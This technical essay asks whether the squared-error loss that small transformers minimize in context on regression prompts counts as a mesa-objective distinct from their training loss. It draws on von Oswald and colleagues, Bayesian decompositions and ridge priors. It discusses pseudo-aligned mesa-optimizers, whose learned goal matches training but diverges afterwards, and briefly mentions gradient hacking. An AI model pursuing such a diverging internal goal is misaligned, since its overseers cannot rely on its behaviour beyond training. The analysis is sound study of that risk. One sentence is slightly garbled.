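# Whether an in-context least-squares objective is a distinct mesa-objective

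## Two losses: the one that trains the network and the one inside it

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can often handle a new case of a task when the prompt contains a few worked examples, even though their weights don't change as they process it. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is hard to study in language because nobody can specify the correct continuation of an arbitrary prompt. From 2022 on, several groups therefore trained small transformers to fit a linear function to a handful of data points, a problem with a known best answer.

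Those networks learned to predict as if they were fitting the function themselves, by reducing squared error on the examples in the prompt. If that description is right, there are two losses. Engineers choose the outer loss, and training lowers it by changing the network's weights. The network lowers the inner loss separately for each prompt, by adjusting a temporary linear model that exists only in its activations, the intermediate numbers of a single run. Some researchers call the inner loss a mesa-objective, a term from AI safety for an objective that a network acquires in training. Others object that it is just the outer loss applied to the data in the prompt.

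### In-context linear regression

To make one training task, an experimenter draws a hidden weight vector w_true at random, draws n inputs x_1, …, x_n, and computes a target y_i = w_true·x_i for each of them. (The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up.) Some set-ups add noise to the targets. The prompt consists of the pairs (x_i, y_i), known as the context examples, and one further input x_q, the query, without its target y_q. The network outputs a guess ŷ for the missing target. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ for short, to lower

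L_train(θ) = E[(ŷ − y_q)²],

where E stands for the average over all the tasks that the experimenter might draw.

The best-known version of the experiment is in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). Most prompts had ten examples, and each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1. The true weights came from a standard normal distribution, and no noise was added. Every training step used a new batch of tasks, so no task came up twice. A network cannot do well by storing one good weight vector in θ, because the next prompt has a different w_true. Whatever it gets right about the new task has to come from the examples.

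A statistician with the same ten pairs would look for the w that minimises

L(w) = ½ Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)².

This is the in-context loss, the function that the network's forward pass (one run of a prompt through the network) supposedly reduces. It sums over the context examples only and excludes the query's target. When the data are noisy or scarce, it usually helps to add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. Least squares with this penalty is ridge regression, and the penalty amounts to a prior assumption about which weights are likely. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) uses 1/(2λ) in place of λ/2, so a large λ in that paper means a weak penalty.

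*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, points out that the problem is attractive because its statistically natural answers are known. It also stresses that a network which does ridge regression in context is more than a fixed linear predictor, because it computes an estimate in its activations from the data in its context. One can therefore ask which estimator training has produced.

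### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent is the plainest way of lowering L(w). Start from some w_0, work out in which direction the loss rises fastest, and take a step of size η the other way. For the squared error above, one step gives

w_1 = w_0 + η Σ_i (y_i − w_0·x_i) x_i.

Each example pulls the weights along its own input, in proportion to how badly the current weights miss its target. If w_0 is zero the errors are simply the targets, so w_1 = η Σ_i y_i x_i, and the prediction for the query is

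w_1·x_q = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q).

Attention layers, the main component of a transformer, can compute exactly this expression. Such a layer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers. In the regression experiments each context example is one token, e_i = (x_i, y_i), and the query is the token e_q = (x_q, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown target. From every token the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying it with three matrices of trained weights: a key, a value and a query vector. (The query vector is a piece of attention machinery. That it shares a name with the query input is bad luck.) To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query vector with the key of every context token, which yields one score per example. Ordinary attention then passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear self-attention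 leaves the softmax out, and the layer's output is just the sum of the values, each multiplied by its raw score:

output at e_q = Σ_i v_i (k_i·q).

It remains to choose the three matrices.

1. Let the key matrix copy the input out of each context token and drop the target, so that k_i = x_i.
2. Let the query matrix do the same for the query token, so that q = x_q.
3. Let the value matrix copy the target and scale it by the step size, so that v_i = η y_i.

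The layer's output is now η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q), which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. The layer never stores w_1, so the temporary linear model is present only in the sense that the output depends on x_q exactly as w_1·x_q would.

Consider a context with two examples that have scalar inputs, x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 4), a query x_q = 3, a start at w = 0 and a step size of 0.1. The sum Σ_i y_i x_i is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10, so one step moves w from 0 to 1, and the prediction for the query is 3. The attention layer computes the same prediction without computing w. The first example contributes 0.1·2·(1·3) = 0.6 and the second 0.1·4·(2·3) = 2.4, which add up to 3. The layer therefore lowers the in-context loss from 10 to 2.5 but does not minimise it. Full least squares would reach w = 2, which fits both examples exactly, giving a loss of 0 and a prediction of 6.

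The construction that von Oswald and colleagues published differs in a few details. Their loss has a factor of 1/(2N), where N is the number of examples, which changes the effective step size but not the location of the minimum. They also allow a nonzero w_0, stored in the value matrix. Their layer writes the prediction into the query token with a minus sign, which a final multiplication by −1 removes. This sign lets the same update also replace each context token's target with y_i − w_1·x_i, the part that the new weights don't explain. In the example, the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second such layer then fits these residuals, which adds another 0.5 to w and brings the prediction to 4.5. Stacking k layers gives k steps of gradient descent, with each layer changing the data instead of the weights that textbook gradient descent would change.

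### What training produced

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training a neural network often fails to find such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear self-attention on the regression tasks and compared it with a control layer whose weights they set by hand. The control had one free number, the step size, which they tuned on 10,000 tasks.

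On 10,000 further tasks, the trained layer and the hand-set one made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query. When a prediction is linear in x_q, this response is the implicit weight vector, so the comparison covers the temporary model as well as its output at one point. Two different algorithms might still produce matching models, so the group also compared the weights. Only certain products of the weight matrices affect the output, and after one rescaling those products visibly matched between the two layers. A third layer, with weights halfway between the trained and hand-set ones, had the same loss as both.

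They then moved the data away from what the layer had been trained on, by stretching the inputs or the true weights. The trained layer and the gradient step continued to agree, including in how badly they did. The small example shows why a fixed step fails on stretched inputs. Double both inputs and keep the true weight at 2, so that x = (2, 4) and y = (4, 8). The sum Σ_i y_i x_i is now 40, and a step of 0.1 carries w from 0 straight past the solution to 4, where the in-context loss is 40, as high as at the start. Least squares would have found w = 2 at any scale. That the trained layer breaks down along with the gradient step is, to my mind's eye of the evidence, 

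stronger support for the one-step description than the agreement on familiar data, since a layer that computed the full solution would not fail in this way.

Later that year two groups proved what the experiment had suggested. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assumed Gaussian inputs, Gaussian true weights and noisy targets, and showed that the one-layer linear model with the lowest possible training loss performs one gradient step from zero on L(w). They rewrite the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge solution for the same prompt, so lowering the loss brings those weights closer to the ridge solution on average. The layer cannot reach that solution exactly, because ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs,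 which a single linear layer cannot compute. It can produce a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i, and the optimal η gives the multiple closest to the ridge solution on average.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues independently reached the same result for noiseless data in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). They also found that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, in which a matrix determined by the training data rescales the gradient so that the step is larger in some directions. Mahankali and colleagues found that the targets matter less than the inputs. Even when a random neural network generates the targets, the best single layer takes a step on the loss of a linear model, probably because the architecture can't do anything else.

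These results concern attention without softmax. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head did not match the gradient step, but adding a second head closed much of the gap by cancelling an offset that softmax introduces. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends the linear version as a stand-in for study, partly because its loss can be calculated exactly and partly because it trains much like a full transformer. With more layers, the trained models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, making the remaining problem easier to solve, described these models well. The evidence for them is weaker than for one linear layer, where the trained weights agree with the proofs. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) calls the experimental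 case for gradient descent "still unclear" and instead constructs a small transformer that outputs the exact least-squares estimate.

### From regression prompts to next-token prediction

One could object that the design of the regression experiments guaranteed their result, since the network was trained to solve regression problems already laid out in pairs. Language models are instead trained to predict each next token in a sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues studied this case in their second paper.

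Their sequences came from linear dynamical systems. Each state s_t is a short list of numbers, and the next state is s_{t+1} = A s_t + noise, where A is a matrix and the noise is small. For each sequence they drew a new random orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects the state without stretching it. The transformer had to predict every next state from the states so far, and the training loss was the sum of the squared errors over all positions. They didn't mark any part of the sequence as examples or as a query.

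Still, a sequence of this kind contains a regression problem. Each state is an input and its successor is the target, so at position t the past supplies the loss

L_t(Φ) = ½‖s_2 − Φs_1‖² + … + ½‖s_t − Φs_{t−1}‖²,

where the matrix Φ plays the part that w played before. Proposition 1 of the paper carries the earlier construction over. It assumes tokens that already hold the current state, the previous state and an initial prediction Φ_0 s_t. Given these, one linear attention layer can replace the initial prediction by (Φ_0 − η∇L_t(Φ_0)) s_t, the prediction after one gradient step on L_t. It does so at all positions in parallel, each with its own loss. In a standard sequence the tokens do not come in this form, and earlier layers have to join neighbouring states into pairs first.

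When the group trained a single linear layer on tokens of the required form, its loss converged to that of one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting point, and the two loss curves also agreed along the sequence. The trained weight matrices showed the predicted block pattern and a fainter one, which the paper attributes to training having found a modified version of the in-context loss. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) acknowledged that for deeper models the group had to fall back on probes, simple decoders that test which quantities can be read from the activations.

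In a control experiment in the appendix, von Oswald and colleagues used the same matrix A for every sequence and varied only the starting state. A single trained layer then did far better than a gradient step, its weights had less structure, and they found no evidence of the in-context algorithm. If A never changes, training can store it in θ, and there is nothing left to estimate from the sequence. So squared error in the training loss produces squared-error fitting inside the network only if the tasks also vary.

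### Base objective and mesa-objective

The vocabulary for the two losses predates these experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

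Training a neural network is a search in this sense, over possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the criterion by which it selects among networks the base objective. Sometimes the trained network is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the counterpart of "meta"). The criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write down the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes out of training and is whatever criterion happened to give good results there.

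The two objectives can therefore differ. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across all kinds of data, and pseudo-aligned if they agree on the training data but not beyond it. In the standard example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it receives a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so the training reward does not distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent whose mesa-objective is to reach doors still goes to a blue door, but one whose mesa-objective is to reach red things goes, just as skilfully, to a red object that earns no reward.

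In the regression case, the base objective is L_train(θ), the expected squared error on the query. The trained transformer is the candidate mesa-optimizer, and the in-context loss L(w) is its candidate mesa-objective. Von Oswald and colleagues call L(w) a mesa-objective and present their models as a concrete toy case of mesa-optimization. These terms fit imperfectly. A one-layer model takes a single step and never computes the value of L(w), so it searches only in a weak sense. Its output is also a sum of the targets weighted by the similarity of each x_i to x_q. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing and can describe it without mentioning a loss. In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues accept this equivalence but say it holds only for a single layer, while deeper models transform the targets step by step.

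If the label fits, the counterpart of the blue door would be a prompt on which the network lowers L(w) and does worse on the query as a result. The stretched inputs from the example above are not such a prompt, because the step overshot and neither the in-context loss nor the query error fell. This failure shows that the network optimized poorly, which is not evidence that it has a different objective.

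Training a transformer lowers its expected error on the query. When the trained transformer lowers the squared error on the examples in its prompt, is that in-context loss a distinct objective? If the two losses differ in some component, can that difference cause the network to reach a low in-context loss but a high expected query error?

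## The argument that the two losses coincide, and what "coincide" could mean

The case against calling the in-context loss a distinct objective fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. The examples in the prompt fix the in-context loss.
2. The in-context loss has the same form as the training loss, since both are squared prediction errors.
3. A mesa-objective is distinct from the base objective only if the two can diverge.

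Therefore the network has no distinct mesa-objective.

The maze agent from Hubinger and colleagues shows why the argument is appealing. An agent that seeks red things stores that criterion in its weights, so it can still seek them in a maze where they earn no reward. The regression network seems to store no such criterion. It takes its inputs and targets from the prompt and reduces squared error on them, much as the engineers reduced squared error when they trained it.

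Proponents of the mesa-objective supplied the first two premises themselves. In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that the forward pass optimizes an inner loss "constructed from its in-context data". Their second paper, on sequences of states s_1, s_2, and so on, prints the two losses a page apart. The training loss is

E[½ Σ_t ‖s_{t+1} − f_t(s_1, …, s_t; θ)‖²],

where f_t is the network's prediction from the states so far. The in-context loss L_t(Φ) also adds up half the squared error of predicting the next state, but only over the past of one sequence, and its temporary model Φ sees just the latest state, whereas the network sees them all. Still, the family resemblance is hard to miss.

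The third premise comes from the reason people worry about mesa-optimizers. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the problem is that nothing guarantees a mesa-optimizer's objective coincides with the cost function used in training, because the two only have to agree on the training data. If that is the problem, it doesn't arise for an internal objective that has to agree with the training loss everywhere.

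The third premise is wrong, though, as a definition of "mesa-objective". Hubinger and colleagues allow for robust alignment, and that category would be empty if an objective that agreed with the base objective did not count as a mesa-objective. They also point out that a trained network's output no longer depends on the base objective. If the engineers changed their scoring rule after training, the frozen network would make the same predictions. A defender of the objection can accept all this and answer that there is no reason to treat a second objective separately if it always agrees with the first. The premise is reasonable if "distinct" means "different enough to matter".

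### The 2022 thread

Parts of the objection appeared as soon as the first paper came out, in the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a link post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. A commenter called davidad described the result as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter thought this missed the point, since the function being optimized had nothing to do with consequences in the world. Someone replied by quoting the 2019 definition of an optimizer and observing that these transformers do use gradient descent to optimize a particular objective, squared error. The same person added in parentheses that this is "very similar to the outer optimization loop" that alters the network's parameters.

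That aside briefly states the second premise, but it came from someone defending the word "mesa-optimization". The reply treats the similarity of the two loops as no obstacle to using the word, which is correct under the 2019 definition. One can therefore accept that the losses look alike and still think the network has a mesa-objective.

The blogger nostalgebraist was more sceptical in a comment that the post later quoted, arguing mainly that the squared-error step is hard-coded, so calling the network an optimizer is vacuous. But nostalgebraist ended with two possibilities for real language models. In-context learning might involve working out the objective from the context, in which case the regression result cannot explain it. Or the objective might be fixed ("perhaps LM loss itself?"), and then it makes sense to ask whether the model takes gradient steps on it internally. LM loss, the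 language-modelling loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and engineers train language models to lower it. If the second possibility held, a language model would fit a temporary model to its prompt using the same loss that had trained its own weights. In sequence experiments a year later, von Oswald and colleagues found the squared-error counterpart of this in small transformers.

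A fixed objective also shows that the first premise is ambiguous. In the regression network, the trained weights determine the squaring, the summing and the treatment of y_i as the target for x_i, and these are the same for every prompt. The prompt supplies the numbers for this formula. In the sequence models, the network also constructs the pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues write that the mesa-objective is defined only once early layers have joined neighbouring states. So the examples determine the in-context loss given a formula that training has already fixed. If training has put anything else into the formula, the examples alone do not determine what the network minimizes.

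The argument also doesn't show that the two losses cannot diverge, even if the prompt fixes the in-context loss and that loss has the same form as the training loss. The in-context loss measures error on targets the network has seen, while the training loss measures error on a target it has not seen, and a model can fit the first closely while missing the second. The objection needs a specific account of what the two losses are supposed to share.

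### Four kinds of sameness

Someone who calls the in-context loss and the training loss "the same objective" might mean any of four things:

- Same function: the two losses assign the same number to the same argument.
- Same minimizer: whatever makes one of them as low as possible does the same for the other.
- Same predictions on training prompts: on the kind of prompt that training used, minimizing the in-context loss gives the output that a network with the lowest possible training loss would give.
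- Same predictions on all prompts: the outputs also match on prompts unlike any in training.

The two losses are not the same function, because they take different inputs. L_train takes a setting of the network's weights θ and returns a number. L takes a temporary weight vector w, which in the best-known experiment is a list of ten numbers, and θ cannot be substituted for w. L also changes with every prompt, whereas there is only one L_train.

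An essay on an AI safety forum builds a general argument on this observation. According to the essay, a base optimizer searches through systems, so the base objective scores systems. A mesa-optimizer searches through something else, such as moves in Go, and its mesa-objective scores those. The two functions have different domains (or types, in programming terms), and the 2019 framework never defines what it would mean for them to agree. The essay concludes that they are in general incomparable. Robust alignment would then be an odd extreme case at best and impossible at worst, and any trained model that optimizes would be under pressure towards a goal that nobody designed.

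For the in-context loss, this would refute the claim that the two losses coincide, but it would also refute any claim that they diverge, because divergence requires a comparison too. The red-door example would then make no sense, when it plainly does make sense.

Readers of the essay made similar replies. One imagined a robot that wants to fill the world with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with staples. Each robot's preferences guide a search over its own actions, so by the essay's reasoning nobody could call the robots misaligned with each other. But both act on the same world, and either robot's preferences can be used to score the states of that world. Another reader asked how a simple reinforcement learner that has trained until its values converge could have failed to learn its base objective. That is a fair question about the learner's behaviour, but it doesn't settle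 which internal function to compare with the base objective.

The most useful reply gives a recipe for comparing the two objectives. One first writes the base objective as an average, over tasks, of a score for the model's output on each task. One then maps each candidate that the mesa-optimizer searches through to the output it produces, and gives that output the candidate's score under the mesa-objective. Both objectives now score outputs, so one can compare them task by task. The essay had conceded that such a comparison might be possible for a specific class of base objectives if someone spelled it out.

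In regression, a task is a prompt and an output is a guess ŷ for the missing target. The internal candidates are the weight vectors w, each of which produces the guess w·x_q. In the earlier example, with inputs (1, 2), targets (2, 4) and query 3, the in-context loss is 2.5(2 − w)². Since ŷ = 3w, this loss written as a score for guesses is about 0.28(6 − ŷ)², a parabola with its lowest point at 6, the least-squares prediction. When w has more than one component, many weight vectors produce the same guess, and the natural choice is to give that guess the lowest loss among them. If the examples determine the least-squares weights uniquely, the result is again a parabola whose lowest point is the least-squares prediction.

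The base objective scores a guess by its expected squared error on the query, given the prompt. This score is also a parabola in ŷ, and its minimum is at the average value of the missing target among all tasks that could have produced the prompt. Two such parabolas rank all guesses in the same order exactly when their minima are at the same ŷ. Stretching one of them or lifting it by a constant doesn't change the order. So after translation, the mismatch of types leaves only the question of whether the two minima are at the same ŷ for each prompt.

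One can also compare the two objectives as functions of the network's weights, θ. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, which concerns networks that steer their own training, treats the base objective and the mesa-objective this way. It considers requiring both to be indifferent between networks that behave identically on all inputs. In the regression case, one could score θ by the in-context loss that the network's guesses reach, averaged over prompts. This gives the two objectives a common domain, but the network doesn't search through settings of θ during a forward pass. The new function is therefore an outside observer's summary of the mesa-objective and can't be the criterion that the network itself applies.

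### Where the minimizers agree

"Same minimizer" also has to be restated, because one loss is minimized over θ and the other over w. The sensible version compares two weight vectors for each prompt, the one that best fits the context examples and the one that would give the lowest expected error on queries.

In the standard prompts of the best-known experiment, the two losses have the same minimizer by design. Each prompt has ten noise-free examples with ten numbers in each input, so the only weight vector that fits them is almost always w_true, which also predicts every query perfectly. With nine examples, the plain in-context loss is zero along a whole line of weight vectors, most of which predict queries badly. If the targets are noisy, the best fit to the examples also fits some of the noise.

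A shared minimizer also matters less for a network that stops before reaching it, as a single attention layer does. Suppose the context contains the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), without noise, and compare two wrong guesses at the weights. One misses the first weight by 1 and gets the second right, which gives an in-context loss of ½·2² = 2. The other gets the first right and misses the second by 1.5, for a loss of ½·1.5² = 1.125. If the two entries of the query vary independently, with mean zero and variance 1, the expected squared errors on the query are 1 and 2.25. The two losses have the same minimizer but rank the two guesses in opposite order, because the examples happened to stretch further in one direction than queries usually do.

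### Training prompts and all prompts

The remaining two senses concern only the network's outputs, and they correspond to the difference between pseudo-alignment and robust alignment. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioral objective, which a system's behaviour appears to optimize and which can be inferred from its outputs, from the mesa-objective, which the system actually uses. Matching predictions therefore can't show that two networks share an internal loss, or that either has one.

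The training loss, L_train, is an average over the prompts that training can produce, so the network's output on any other prompt does not affect it. Taken literally, the base objective does not rank outputs on those other prompts, and the mesa-objective can neither agree nor disagree with it there. To say that the two agree on all prompts, one has to extend the base objective. The most natural way is to keep the scoring rule (squared error on the query) and apply it to the new task.

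*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) trains on a loss averaged over tasks but evaluates with a test loss that must be small for every task. The test loss also measures the distance to the expected next state, ignoring the noise in the actual one. A network can fail on rare tasks and still have a low average loss, so it can do very well by the first standard and fail the second. The paper notes that the uniform standard is hard to train on directly, although several proofs show that transformers trained on the average can meet it. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly distinguishes generalizing to new prompts from generalizing to new tasks, and stresses that a transformer's in-context algorithm is useful only relative to some population of tasks.

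Anyone who objects that the in-context objective cannot diverge from the training objective should say whether they mean on training prompts or on all prompts. The claim is much stronger for all prompts, and the standard worry about mesa-optimizers concerns prompts outside training.

### The objection without the resemblance

So far the objection has relied on the similarity between two formulas. It becomes stronger if it relies instead on what training rewards.

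The training loss is an average over tasks, and one can take that average in two stages, first over everything that the prompt leaves open and then over prompts. If P stands for the whole prompt, including the query input, then

L_train(θ) = E_P[ E[(ŷ − y_q)² | P] ].

The inner average is the expected query error given this prompt. Let m(P) be the average value of the missing target given P. Writing ŷ − y_q as (ŷ − m(P)) + (m(P) − y_q) and squaring gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because ŷ and m(P) are fixed once the prompt is fixed and y_q is m(P) on average. What remains is

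E[(ŷ − y_q)² | P] = (ŷ − m(P))² + Var(y_q | P).

The variance is the uncertainty that the prompt leaves about the target, and no network can reduce it. The network controls only the first term, which is zero when ŷ = m(P). A predictor that is free to choose its output separately for each prompt therefore minimizes the training loss, which is the base objective, by outputting m(P) for every prompt.

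Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build a theory on this identity. They call the two terms, averaged over prompts, the Bayes Gap and the Posterior Variance. They measure error against the noise-free value of the function and average over contexts of different lengths, but these differences are not essential. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same split to judge any in-context learning algorithm, whether or not a transformer runs it, by the size of its Bayes Gap. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that ordinary least squares is itself an in-context learner, since it takes in examples and returns predictions. Trained in-context learners differ in that their learning algorithm can be the solution to an optimization problem over a distribution of prompts.

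Given this, the objection doesn't need its second premise. For every training prompt, one prediction is best under the base objective, and training pushes the network towards it. If the network reaches that prediction by minimizing some temporary loss, that loss is a way to calculate an answer the base objective had already determined. The temporary loss may look quite unlike the training loss, but this would matter no more than whether someone multiplies by long multiplication or with logarithms.

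How well this holds depends on how close real networks come to the ideal predictor. A single linear attention layer has to use one step size for all prompts, so training produces a compromise between them. Larger networks are less constrained. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the Bayes Gap. The bound falls as the training prompts become longer and more numerous, down to a floor that depends on how many features the network can represent. It applies to the network with the lowest error on its training prompts, which gradient-based training may not find. They also show that the Bayes Gap can grow by an amount proportional to the distance between the training and test distributions when the inputs in a prompt come from a different distribution than in training. The ideal predictor has no Bayes Gap by definition,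 so any such divergence comes from the trained network.

A direct test gave a more awkward result for the objection. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on noisy regression prompts with up to 16 examples, but drew the true weights from a fixed list of tasks, so m(P) can be calculated exactly. It is the prediction made by an average of the listed weight vectors, each weighted in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the vector's summed squared error on the context examples and σ² is the noise variance. When the list had up to about 64 tasks, the trained network closely matched this optimum on the listed tasks and did badly on new ones. With longer lists it moved away from the optimum and towards ridge regression, which is the best predictor when the true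 weights are drawn directly from the underlying normal distribution. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts per task moved the network closer to ridge regression.

These networks did not fully minimize their training loss, and because of that they did far better on unfamiliar tasks than a perfect minimizer would have. This is the reverse of the usual account of mesa-optimizers, in which the trained system does what the base objective rewards during training and something worse afterwards. It also means the base objective did not determine the networks' answers, even on training prompts. How much this weakens the objection depends on the set-up. There was no such conflict in von Oswald and colleagues' set-up, because they drew a fresh task for every prompt, so the same predictor was best for training and for new tasks of the same kind.

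### What the decomposition leaves open

The decomposition makes the third premise precise by defining divergence on a prompt as a difference between ŷ and m(P). In this sense, an ideal predictor cannot diverge on training prompts. But the decomposition does not support the first premise, that the examples fix the loss, or the second, that the loss has the same form as the training loss.

A small example shows the trouble with the first. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and 2, equally likely, and the noise has variance 1. The prompt has one example, input 1 with target 2, and the query is 3. The weight 1 misses the target by 1, so its relative likelihood is exp(−½) ≈ 0.61, while the weight 2 fits exactly and has relative likelihood 1. Normalizing gives probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is therefore 0.38·3 + 0.62·6, or about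 4.87. Least squares on the same example gives w = 2 and predicts 6, which raises the expected squared error on the query from about 3.1 to 4.4.

Suppose the list had contained 2 and 4 instead. The prompt would be the same, but the best prediction would be about 6.72. A network that predicts well in both cases must use something it learned in training, and if it predicts by minimizing a loss, that loss must depend on more than the examples in the prompt.

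This is easy to overlook when prompts are long. When tasks come from a mixture of several families, such as linear functions and curves, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the family vanishes exponentially fast as the number of examples grows. With enough examples, most of what training contributed no longer affects the prediction, so the first premise becomes nearly true, though it is least true for short or noisy prompts.

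The second premise is no stronger. The decomposition determines which number the network should output, but not how the network should compute it. In the example with two tasks, the squared errors on the context appear as exponents in a weighted average, and the result minimizes neither of them. These errors are squared only because the noise was Gaussian, whereas the squared error in the training loss makes the average of the possible targets the best guess. The similarity between the two formulas does not show that a squared error on the query requires a squared error on the examples.

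## The prior and the penalty: the part of the loss that the prompt does not supply

The examples in the prompt don't fully determine the in-context loss, contrary to the objection's first premise. The example with two listed tasks shows this, but such a list is artificial, and its ideal predictor doesn't minimize a loss of the usual kind. In most regression experiments, the true weights come from a normal distribution, so the ideal predictor minimizes the squared error over the context examples plus a penalty on large weights. The prompt determines the squared error, but the strength of the penalty has to come from training.

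### Ridge regression as the best prediction

Suppose that each entry of w_true comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the targets contain normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a weight vector w, given the context examples, is proportional to

exp(−Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² / 2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²).

The factor with the targets is large when w explains the examples well, and the other factor is large when weights like w are common among the tasks. The most probable w is the one that makes the product largest. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and multiplying by σ² gives an equivalent problem, which is to minimize

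½ Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = σ²/τ².

This is the loss of ridge regression. A normal density has its peak at its mean, so the minimizer is also the average of all weight vectors that could have produced the examples. Its product with x_q is m(P), the prediction with the lowest training loss. The minimizer is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the targets and I is the identity matrix. Noisy targets make λ large, which pulls the minimizer towards zero, while a wide spread of true weights makes λ small.

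In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek et al. (2022) tested whether trained transformers follow this formula. They trained networks on eight-dimensional problems with different values of σ² and τ², then compared the predictions with ridge regression at several penalty strengths, using prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the penalty matters most. At every ratio they tried, the ridge predictor closest to the transformer was the one with λ = σ²/τ². The prompts don't include this ratio, so the networks must have learned it in training.

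The prior matters even without noise, when the best λ shrinks to zero. With fewer than eight noise-free examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, so the data-fit term is zero for all of them. The transformers' predictions matched those of the smallest such vector, which is also the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero. Using the smallest vector is best only because the training weights were centred on zero.

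Some ridge-like behaviour has a different cause. On noise-free data, transformers with two to four layers still behaved most like ridge regression, and only those with eight or more layers matched least squares. The best penalty on such data is zero, so the prior can't explain the shrinkage in the smaller networks, which probably lacked the capacity to do better.

A normal prior can also have a centre other than zero and a different width in each direction. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the best estimate for a prior with any mean μ_0 and covariance matrix Σ_0. The penalty becomes (σ²/2)(w − μ_0)ᵀΣ_0⁻¹(w − μ_0), which pulls the estimate towards μ_0, most strongly along directions in which the true weights vary least. The network therefore has to supply the penalty's centre and shape as well as its strength.

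### Where a transformer can store the prior

A network needs no separate penalty term to do this. In a single linear attention layer, the matrices that set the gradient step can hold the prior too. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, calculated the best step for a simplified layer of this kind, with inputs of covariance H and training prompts of N examples. The layer averages y_i x_i over the examples and multiplies the result by

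Γ = (H + (1/N)·(H + (tr(H) + σ²/τ²)·I))⁻¹,

where tr(H) is the sum of the input variances. Ridge regression would use the inputs in the prompt at this point, but the layer substitutes H, the covariance of its training inputs. The ratio σ²/τ² is part of Γ, and Γ is part of the trained weights.

N is also fixed, so the layer applies the penalty appropriate to N examples whatever the length of the prompt. In ridge regression on n examples, the penalty has less effect as n grows because there is more data to outweigh it. A prompt with fewer than N examples therefore gets too little shrinkage. Wu and colleagues work out the effect on error in several cases. If the input variances fall off as i⁻ᵃ over successive directions, with a above 1, and the test prompts have only M examples, the layer's excess error is larger than that of ridge regression by a factor that grows like (N/M)^(1/a). For some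 other input distributions, the mismatch adds almost no error.

The starting weights w_0 should hold the centre of the prior, so that a prompt without useful examples gives the average task's prediction. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) proved in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* that linear attention alone cannot store this centre when the query token has a zero in place of its target. The sequence construction of von Oswald and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that tokens already contain an initial prediction. Adding a linear multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, solves it. Every optimal block of this kind in effect takes one gradient step from learned starting weights.

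The missing centre can cause large errors. With 20 dimensions, 40 noise-free examples, and true weights scattered with variance 1 around (10, …, 10), the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove puts the squared error of attention alone above 32. A predictor that ignored the examples and always used the mean weights would have an error of 20.

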